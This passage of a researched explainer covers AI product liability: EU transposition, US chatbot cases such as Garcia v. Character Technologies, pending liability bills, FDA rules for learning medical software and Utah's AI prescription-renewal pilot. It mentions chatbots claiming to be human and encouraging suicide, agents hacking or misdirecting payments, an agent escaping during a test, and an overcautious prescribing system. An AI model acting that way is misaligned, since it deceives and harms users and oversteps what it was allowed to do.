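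Germany has since joined the states that are ready, with a new law that applies from 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision since 1989. Austria sent out a draft for consultation in October, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament as of 4 December.

The directive generally forbids states to adopt stricter or weaker rules, but it allows some differences. According to an August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025), Germany and eight other states are keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft omits it.

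Other differences may exceed what the directive permits. Finland's draft would not require defendants to create new documents, although the directive's preamble calls for them to compile evidence where necessary. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to rely on technical complexity, which the directive does not expressly allow.

A directive does not bind private companies until a state puts it into national law, so victims can lose money when a state is late. If the family with the heating controller lived in Vienna and Austria's old law still applied, they would have to pay for the first €500 of property damage themselves and would probably get nothing for the files. Their claim would fall from €9,800 to €8,500, and the maker could argue that the controller had learned the dangerous behavior only after the sale.

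## American courts and bills that call chatbots products

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, and state statutes on the subject rarely mention software. The EU's 2024 directive defines software as a product, but American claimants have to establish this in each lawsuit, often at the start, when the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge decides that an AI system is not a product, the strict liability claim ends before the claimant can see any of the company's internal documents.

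### Mushrooms and risk scores

Many courts begin with the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that someone distributes commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Software can fail this test because it is intangible or supplies only information.

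*Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the classic case on whether information counts as a product. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

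In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the claimant lost on both grounds. New Jersey courts used a formula to estimate how likely defendants were to abscond or commit another crime if released before trial. A man released under this system allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers days later, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the formula. The Third Circuit, which had refused to hold the chemical plant's engineers strictly liable in 1968, rejected her claim under New Jersey law because the foundation had not distributed the formula commercially and because a formula is neither tangible nor similar to something tangible. The court added that strict liability for guidance and recommendations would raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

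One defence of both results is that a person read the information and decided what to do with it. The mushroom hunters chose which mushrooms to eat, and a judge decided to release the defendant. This defence is weaker for an AI agent that acts before anyone has read its output.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product. The app, Character A.I., lets users talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional people or characters users invent. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to *Game of Thrones* characters, in conversations that became romantic and sexual, and also to a character that posed as a licensed therapist. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted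 within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

Garcia blamed the way the company had built the app. The characters wrote "Uhm", showed the moving dots of someone typing and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

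She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built a similar chatbot. Google had refused to release that chatbot in 2021, citing its safety policies. It later supplied Character Technologies with computing power, and in August 2024 agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Character argued software is not a tangible good. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary for law students, reports that Character also called the app a service. Its main argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what the characters say. The defendants compared the characters to those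 in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She agreed that Character could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but found that the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, so the defendants needed to show how chatbots resemble them. She was not prepared to treat the output as speech "at this stage". In a footnote she added that the chatbot itself is not a person and has no constitutional rights.

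Conway treated the app as a product where the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", in the central passage quoted by Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This is consistent with the mushroom case, where readers poisoned by following a book's advice could not sue over a defective product, but could have if the glue in its binding had poisoned them.

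Conway also kept Google in the case, because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a defective component and substantially helped to integrate it into the app. Conway allowed the claim that Google had knowingly aided Character's wrongdoing as well. Her ruling on Google matters for other AI products because many companies build their apps on another company's model.

The ruling was narrow. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Her decision does not bind other courts. The line between the app and its expression is also unclear. A missing age check is plainly part of the app. A character's claim to be human could be a design choice or a line of fiction. A single reply that encourages suicide is expression, but it was produced by the company's training, which is arguably part of the design.

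The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court considered these questions. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman had predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits. He thought early victories might give claimants false hope, or that lawsuits might eventually "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry. The settlement supports neither outcome, but it shows why the product label matters so much at the start of a case. A company that cannot get a claim dismissed has to choose between a trial and a settlement.

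### Three bills that would settle the question

Garcia also testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, objecting to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Later that month, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*. The bill cites the deaths of teenagers among its reasons and would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI products.

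New Jersey's A5607 and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act followed in October 2026. All three would let some claimants win without proving carelessness, but they cover different systems and victims.

| | AI LEAD Act | A5607 | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Almost any software that predicts, recommends, decides or acts | Chatbots, including general-purpose ones | AI agents |
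| Who is liable | The developer, and in some cases the deployer | Companies that make a chatbot or make it available | The developer |
| Who is protected | People and companies | Mainly users | Third parties harmed by agents |
| Liable despite reasonable care? | Yes, for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Yes | Yes |
| Stage reached | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not enacted | In an Assembly committee in mid-November 2026 | Discussion draft released on 7 October 2026 |

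The AI LEAD Act has the widest definition. It covers software that uses any "algorithmic or computational methods" to affect decisions or actions, so the formula in *Rodgers* would probably count as a product. A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Only the last of these claims involves strict liability. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, whereas the European directive excludes purely financial loss.

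A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It might also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach. A developer could not use its contracts to limit its liability unreasonably. States could still pass stronger laws.

A5607 is narrower but stricter. Its sponsors adapted a model bill by advocacy groups: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates information in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". That would include ChatGPT and a shop's customer service bot, but probably not the formula in *Rodgers*.

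The New Jersey bill would also restrict what companies do with chat logs and require them to assess risks to users every month. An Assembly committee approved it five to one on 19 October, with one abstention. Pizarro (2026), in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*, reports that Republican Paul Kanitra, who abstained, compared its supporters to cavemen trying to stamp out fire. The bill's geographic scope was also questioned. As of 17 November it was before the Appropriations Committee, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. Both chambers and the governor would still have to approve it.

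Trahan's proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, is at an earlier stage. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue when an agent harms them. A5607 largely leaves out these victims. For example, if a company's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital is not the agent's user and has no contract with its developer.

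### A product without a defect

A5607 calls chatbots products but seems to go further than product law, which requires a defect even for strict liability. Under the model bill, a provider whose chatbot injured a user would be liable, however much care it had taken. This rule does not mention a defect. A separate sentence classifies chatbots as products for ordinary product liability claims.

Suppose someone follows a chatbot's good bread recipe and burns a hand on the oven. A court would probably hold that the chatbot did not cause the burn. But if plaintiffs did not have to prove a defect, courts would have to exclude all such cases on causation alone.

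NetChoice (2026), a trade association for online businesses, made this objection to Illinois's HB5044, which uses almost the same wording. It said the bill does not clearly define causing an injury, so a provider might have to pay when a user ignores warnings. It also argued that the definition of a chatbot could cover search results and spoken driving directions. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) lists the bill's return to the House Rules Committee in March as its last action.

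NetChoice's broader argument is less convincing. The group contrasts AI with a brake pad, which stays the same after manufacture and fails in predictable ways, and says nobody can predict every way an AI system might fail. But strict liability was never limited to predictable failures. Traynor wanted the Coca-Cola bottler to pay even if no reasonable inspection would have found the flaw in the bottle. NetChoice also argues that AI systems keep changing through updates and retraining, but this counts against its position because the provider usually makes those changes.

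### Service, platform, tool or product

AI companies generally call their chatbots services, platforms or tools, as Giella notes, and each word suggests a defence. A service provider is normally liable only for carelessness. A platform carries other people's content, and Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from most claims over what their users post, although it is doubtful that it covers text written by a company's own model. Calling a chatbot a tool suggests that its user is responsible for the result. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists the distinction between products and services among the ways defendants have had cases dismissed.

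The sponsors want the product label partly to remove that route. Joe Danielsen, who chairs the New Jersey committee and sponsored A5607, said the bill was "explicitly making it a product under the liability framework". Winters and colleagues also use the word to oppose the idea that a chatbot is a person, with the slogan "products, not people". They compare a chatbot to a charger that starts a fire, which implies that a company cannot blame the chatbot for what it said.

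The senators behind the AI LEAD Act give a more commercial reason. They argue that unpredictable liability threatens businesses as well as the public, and that a federal product law would give developers and deployers more certainty. They also say the bill sets rules for products "without implicating expressive speech". That seems optimistic, because the bill covers psychological and reputational harm, which a chatbot usually causes through words, so defendants would raise the First Amendment again.

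### Design defects in trained behaviour

American product law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect affects every unit, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. Since every copy of a model has the same flaws, most claims against AI developers will probably concern design or warnings.

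Some states test whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, while others test whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. The AI LEAD Act takes the second approach. The claimant must prove that such a design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses.

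This test is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary machine. An engineer can show the jury a table saw with and without a guard, and estimate the cost of the guard and the number of injuries it would prevent. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot's reply because nobody specified the reply. The developer chose the data and training methods, but the reply was produced by billions of numerical values set during training. To prove that another design was better, the claimant may have to show what a differently trained model would have said. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and even the same model can answer the same message differently.

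Improving a model in one respect can also make it worse in another. For example, a chatbot might give a dangerous reply in 100 of a million conversations with people in distress. Different training might reduce that to 20 but make the chatbot refuse to talk to 20,000 people it would otherwise have helped. Jurors could reasonably disagree about which design is safer, and the answer depends on what happens to the people the chatbot turns away.

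The AI LEAD Act deals with part of this problem. Its definition of design includes the choice of training data, training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that a behaviour fell outside the design because nobody intended it. The claimant would still have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative existed, with two exceptions. The claimant would not need to prove an alternative if the design was manifestly unreasonable, and a court could infer a defect from the incident itself if incidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect. For instance, if an accounting agent sent a company's payroll to a stranger, the company might not need to explain what went wrong inside the model.

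The bill's alternative design test refers to its section on careless design, so it is unclear whether the test also applies to strict liability. Both kinds of design claim also depend on the product's condition at the time of sale or distribution. If an agent learned a dangerous habit a year later, the claimant would have to argue that its ability to learn such habits was already a defect. The European directive is clearer on this point because it keeps manufacturers liable for changes within their control.

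For these reasons, claimants will often do better to challenge the features around the model. Age checks, crisis alerts and limits on how long a child can chat are ordinary design choices, and a competitor may already have them. For an agent, the alternative design could be a spending cap or a rule that a person must approve large payments. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) is a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's summary lists mechanisms for human control among the bill's factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective. *Garcia* also encourages such claims, because it lets claimants sue over the app but not over the ideas expressed in it. Lawsuits may therefore lead to more improvement in the controls around models than in the models themselves.

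### The administration's reliance on existing law

In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argued that existing liability laws work better than new ones. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force warned companies that they must report incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

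This was a change of emphasis from a federal framework earlier in the year. As The Fulcrum describes that framework, developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible, since a developer could be liable when its agent acts on its own but not when a criminal directs it. But an agent directed by a criminal may often appear to act on its own, because the criminal can give it a goal and let it choose the method.

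Several experts doubt that existing law supports Bessent's statement. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an agent broke in without anyone telling it to. Stanciuc also reports a broader warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would send a person to court, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the business that used it.

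Weil's warning is strongest for criminal law. In a civil case, the victim can already sue a developer for negligence without showing that anyone intended the harm, but must prove that reasonable care would have prevented it. Product liability would avoid that burden only if the court accepts that the agent is a product and finds it defective. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss and fits poorly when an agent escapes during a test, before the company has sold anything. Bessent was therefore describing something closer to the law the new bills would create than to current law.

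Hawley seems to share some of these doubts. Around the time of the administration's announcement, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed a separate bill on hacking by agents. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), developers and operators could face both civil and criminal liability under the bill. But a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Trahan's draft would hold developers liable even if their precautions were reasonable. The Future of Life Institute would also bar companies from defending themselves by saying that a model "acted on its own".

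Congress could also override state rules on AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft of nearly 300 pages that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 and that would do this. Depending on its final wording, such a law could displace A5607 even if New Jersey passes it.

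## Medical AI as a device, a certified company or a licensed prescriber

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but federal law has long treated some medical software as one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat a program as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA has also tried vetting the companies that write such software. Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system handle prescription renewals, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals.

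### Why learning software upset device law

The present system, which Congress created in 1976, sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need. The riskiest need full approval before sale. Many others take a lighter route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. If no predicate exists, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA classifies the new kind of device and sets controls for it. Later devices can then use that device as their predicate.

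All these routes examine a particular version. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally need a new submission each time they significantly modify a device. That is tolerable for an infusion pump, but a company that would like to retrain its X-ray software every month might stop updating it instead and leave known errors in place, which is worse for patients.

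The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper in April 2019. The AI it had authorised until then was typically "locked", meaning the same input always gave the same result. The FDA suggested that makers of learning software submit two extra documents with their first application, one listing the changes they expected to make and the other describing how they would control the risks.

The paper had no legal force, but in December 2022 Congress expressly authorized the FDA to approve such documents, now called predetermined change control plans. A maker with an approved plan does not have to apply again for changes that follow it. For 510(k) devices, U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot sell an inadequate version on the promise of improving it later. The device must also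 remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

The U.S. Code allows rivals to use only the version of a device that existed before the planned changes as a predicate. Otherwise each new device could differ slightly from one that had already been altered, and after several generations the FDA might clear software that had little in common with anything it had examined.

The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

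### A plan with a numerical limit

Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its plan might look like this, with invented figures:

1. **Changes.** The company may retrain the software up to four times a year on photographs from new clinics. The disease, the type of camera and the restriction to adults stay the same.
2. **Testing.** Each new version examines 2,000 photographs that it has never trained on, of which 400 show the disease. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate must be at least 87 per cent. It must also correctly clear at least 85 per cent of the 1,600 healthy eyes. If it fails either test, the company keeps the old version.
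3. **Effects.** Photographs from new clinics might improve the software overall but make it worse for patients who also have cataracts, so the company reports their results separately.

The first retrained version finds the disease in 368 of the 400 photographs, or 92 per cent. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400), about 2.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 89.3 to 94.7 per cent. The software also clears 1,424 of the healthy eyes, or 89 per cent of them. This version passes, so the company can release it without asking the FDA.

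The next version finds 356 cases, or 89 per cent, which is above the limit. It still fails because the margin of error is now 3.1 points, which puts the lower end of the interval at 85.9 per cent.

A version has to find at least 360 of the 400 cases to pass. One with a true detection rate of only 87 per cent would pass by chance about once in 25 attempts. A company that kept retraining and testing could eventually get a weak version through, so a careful plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh photographs.

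The company could not use this plan to start examining children or looking for glaucoma. Such plans, like the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance, suit software with one job better than a chatbot that will discuss any symptom. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

### Pre-Cert and the limits of device law

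If software changes too often for the FDA to examine every version, the FDA could examine the company that makes the changes instead. The agency began testing this idea in July 2017 with the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert. The FDA would assess a developer's "culture of quality" by measuring how well it designed, tested and maintained its software. A company that passed would get a shorter review of each product and would then have to monitor how the product performed in use.

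Nine companies took part in the FDA's software precertification pilot. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency's final report, attributes this number to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or firms the same questions.

The FDA first reexamined old applications to see whether an appraisal of the company could replace some of the usual documents about its software. It found that reviewers needed either a brief statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report on the appraisal. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. This suggests that reviewers could either trust the certificate or study the evidence behind it, and only trusting it would have saved them much work.

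The agency then prepared mock applications under the new approach to compare with real ones, but the law limited how it could use that approach. It could formally do so only on the De Novo route, where its controls apply to a kind of device rather than a particular maker. If the FDA had set lighter controls for a precertified company's heart-rhythm app, any rival with an equivalent app could have relied on them, even if the FDA had never looked at how that rival company operated. The agency also could not demand information that existing law did not require, and it struggled to compare what the nine companies volunteered.

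The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and that a new system would need legislation. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, one expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the legal power for this approach felt vindicated. Three months later Congress gave the FDA the power to approve change plans, which kept the focus on the device.

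Pre-Cert therefore failed mainly for legal reasons. Few devices were available for the pilot, so it did not establish whether well-run companies make safer software. The idea still has some merit, because a company's testing habits probably change more slowly than its code. But a well-run company can still release a bad product, and a record of making reliable sleep trackers is weak evidence that a company can build software that diagnoses cancer.

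### A bill to make software a practitioner

American law regulates doctors separately from their equipment. States license doctors, and federal law lets pharmacists dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. On 7 January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), which would allow AI to count as such a practitioner.

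Under the bill, state law must authorise the AI system to prescribe the drug, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised the system, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. A similar bill appeared in 2023. By mid-2026 the new bill had got no further than the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

H.R. 238 combines the device and practitioner framings, since the FDA would check the software and a state would decide whether it could practise. But the bill is very brief for such a large change. It sets no examination or duty of supervision, and it does not settle who is liable for a bad prescription or specify what the FDA must have authorised the software to do. On a literal reading, the retina software described above could prescribe eye drops if a state agreed, even though the FDA had tested only its ability to read photographs.

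Physicians who study AI told Stewart (2025), in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*, that the technology needed more research before it could write prescriptions, if it ever should.

### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Utah went ahead without a new federal law. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules to let companies test AI. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The system began operating in January 2026.

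In the agreement, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice while Doctronic keeps to the terms. This does not give the software a licence. The division also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI system handled, even if that clinician never spoke to the patient. The software can therefore do the assessment while a clinician is named as the prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue.

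The permission lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

For a patient, a renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic checks a national prescription database. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
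3. The AI system asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and whether the drug is still working.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and tells the pharmacist that the renewal came from AI. If they don't, the case goes to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

The list of about 190 drugs includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The system cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

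Human oversight is supposed to loosen in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. Doctors then check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals. The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach before moving to the next phase.

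The state was stricter with its second pilot, in which a company called Legion Health renews some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000 (at most nine).

### Results after five months

Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, which would work out as follows for 1,000 requests:

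| What the AI system did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the system | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed this was necessary | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

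*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the review "very reasonable", citing the 97 per cent of recommendations that at least one of two doctors supported. That figure is flattering because a second doctor reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

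If the state counts agreement in the same way for Legion, neither the 97 per cent nor the first doctors' 91 per cent would meet the limit it set. But State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a human doctor might fail Legion's test too. Agreement is a poor measure when the doctors differ, and it would be more useful to know how many of the disputed renewals could have hurt someone.

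About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. None of the disagreements carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

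The sample is too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026.

### Why medical bodies objected

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another medicine or stayed on a drug that no longer suits them.

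The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. It also notes that the board's role is advisory.

Doctronic and the board disagree about what a renewal is. Doctronic's proposal calls most renewals routine and says clinicians often approve them without contacting the patient. If that is how doctors work, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. Patients who cannot get a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need. The board applied a harder standard, describing how renewals ought to work.

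Its objection is still strong for some drugs. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient with an undiagnosed ulcer could answer every question honestly and still get the wrong result, although a busy doctor might also miss the ulcer.

The American College of Physicians objected that agreement between doctors and the system does not by itself prove that the system is safe to work alone. This is probably the best criticism of the published results, because the reviewing doctors judged each renewal on information the AI system had collected. If the system failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, two doctors could read the same incomplete history and both approve the renewal.

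Access to medical records would partly solve this problem. In May the state considered requiring it (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026), and the state later listed better record requirements among its changes to the pilot. It also removed some medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and set up a joint working group with the board.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes opposition to AI prescribing mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors and Doctronic both have a financial interest in who may prescribe, but that does not establish whether the software is safe.

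### A version, an organisation or a performance in practice

| | Device | Company | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator checks | One version and its planned changes | The developer's methods and record | Decisions about real patients |
| Main evidence | Tests on cases with known answers | Appraisals and performance measures | Doctors' reviews, complaints and reports of harm |
| After an update | The maker tests it under the plan or applies again | The certificate continues | Utah's permission continues |
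| What it can easily miss | Problems in everyday use | A bad product from a good company | Rare or unreported harm |

Unlike the other two approaches, Utah's lets the state see how the system deals with patients who forget the name of a drug or describe a symptom vaguely. But it handles updates badly. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have found it overcautious. The agreement does not restart the count of 250 patients after such a change, so doctors could review a cautious version in the first phase and a more permissive one could later work with only occasional checks. A human doctor's habits also change, but usually slowly and for one practice at a time, whereas an update affects every patient at once. A change plan with a fixed test, like the one for the retina software, would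 solve much of this problem.

The framing also determines who supervises the system. Doctronic's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think it is a device that needs FDA permission. The FDA has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach, which leaves the decision to Utah for now.

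One of the long-term models in the state's presentation would combine the two systems. The FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor it during a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then oversee and discipline it as it does doctors. Unlike a doctor, however, software has no livelihood to lose, so suspending its licence would deter bad prescribing only through the cost to the company.

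Utah is expanding its experiment before settling on a regulatory model. By October 2026 it had pilots with four companies, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, while other states have barred AI from posing as a licensed professional.

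## Why programmers do not answer for malpractice

A patient whose doctor falls below the medical profession's standard of care can sue for malpractice. American courts have almost always rejected malpractice claims against programmers. A victim can still sue a software company for ordinary negligence or breach of contract, but the law sets no separate professional standard for programmers. One reason is that software engineering never became a licensed profession in the United States, although Texas tried to make it one.

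### The Texas licence and its opponents

In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineering as a separate branch of engineering, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999). The licence had legal force, unlike the European Parliament's 2017 model licence for robot designers. Speed explains in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999) that offering engineering services without a licence or an exemption was illegal. No examination in software engineering existed yet, so the Texas board relied on experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers.

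The board applied the law only to software work on engineered systems, such as machinery and power equipment, so writing a payroll program did not require a licence. It also exempted engineers who worked only on their full-time employer's products, as long as they did not call themselves engineers outside the company. A consultant who wrote brake software for a car maker therefore needed a licence, but the car maker's own staff did not.

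The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, decided in May 1999 to oppose licensing. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which sets out its reasons, recounts that Texas officials told an ACM panel they wanted the licence to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no test could do this, because programmers had nothing like the building codes that a structural engineer applies. It also expected licensing to have little effect on safety if company employees were exempt.

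John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired a later ACM task force, added practical objections in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*. Every candidate for an engineering licence first had to pass an eight-hour general examination that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The examinations were entirely multiple-choice, which is a poor way to test whether someone can design safe software, and usually took three years to update. Knight and Leveson also asked which of the many people behind a large program would need a licence.

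Those who raise the last objection partly supply a fairly good answer to it. In construction, only the engineer who approves the plans needs a licence, however many people worked on them. A software company could likewise have had one licensed engineer approve each release. But that engineer would have needed agreed standards to check the software against, and nobody had written a comprehensive set for safety-critical systems.

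Four years after Texas introduced its software engineering licence, two sceptical professors wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had "practically no effect", good or bad. They had renamed their software engineering course "software construction", but none of their students had asked about the licence.

A national licensing examination for software engineers began in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs the licensing examinations for American engineers, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings and 19 registrations for April 2018. It ended the examination after April 2019. IEEE-USA, an organisation of American engineers, partly blames the low numbers on the general engineering examination also required for a licence, for which many competent software engineers were unprepared. Software engineers who can pass that examination may still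 qualify through one in computer engineering. The low numbers are weak evidence on whether licensing improves software, since most programmers had no legal need for a licence.

### How courts rejected computer malpractice

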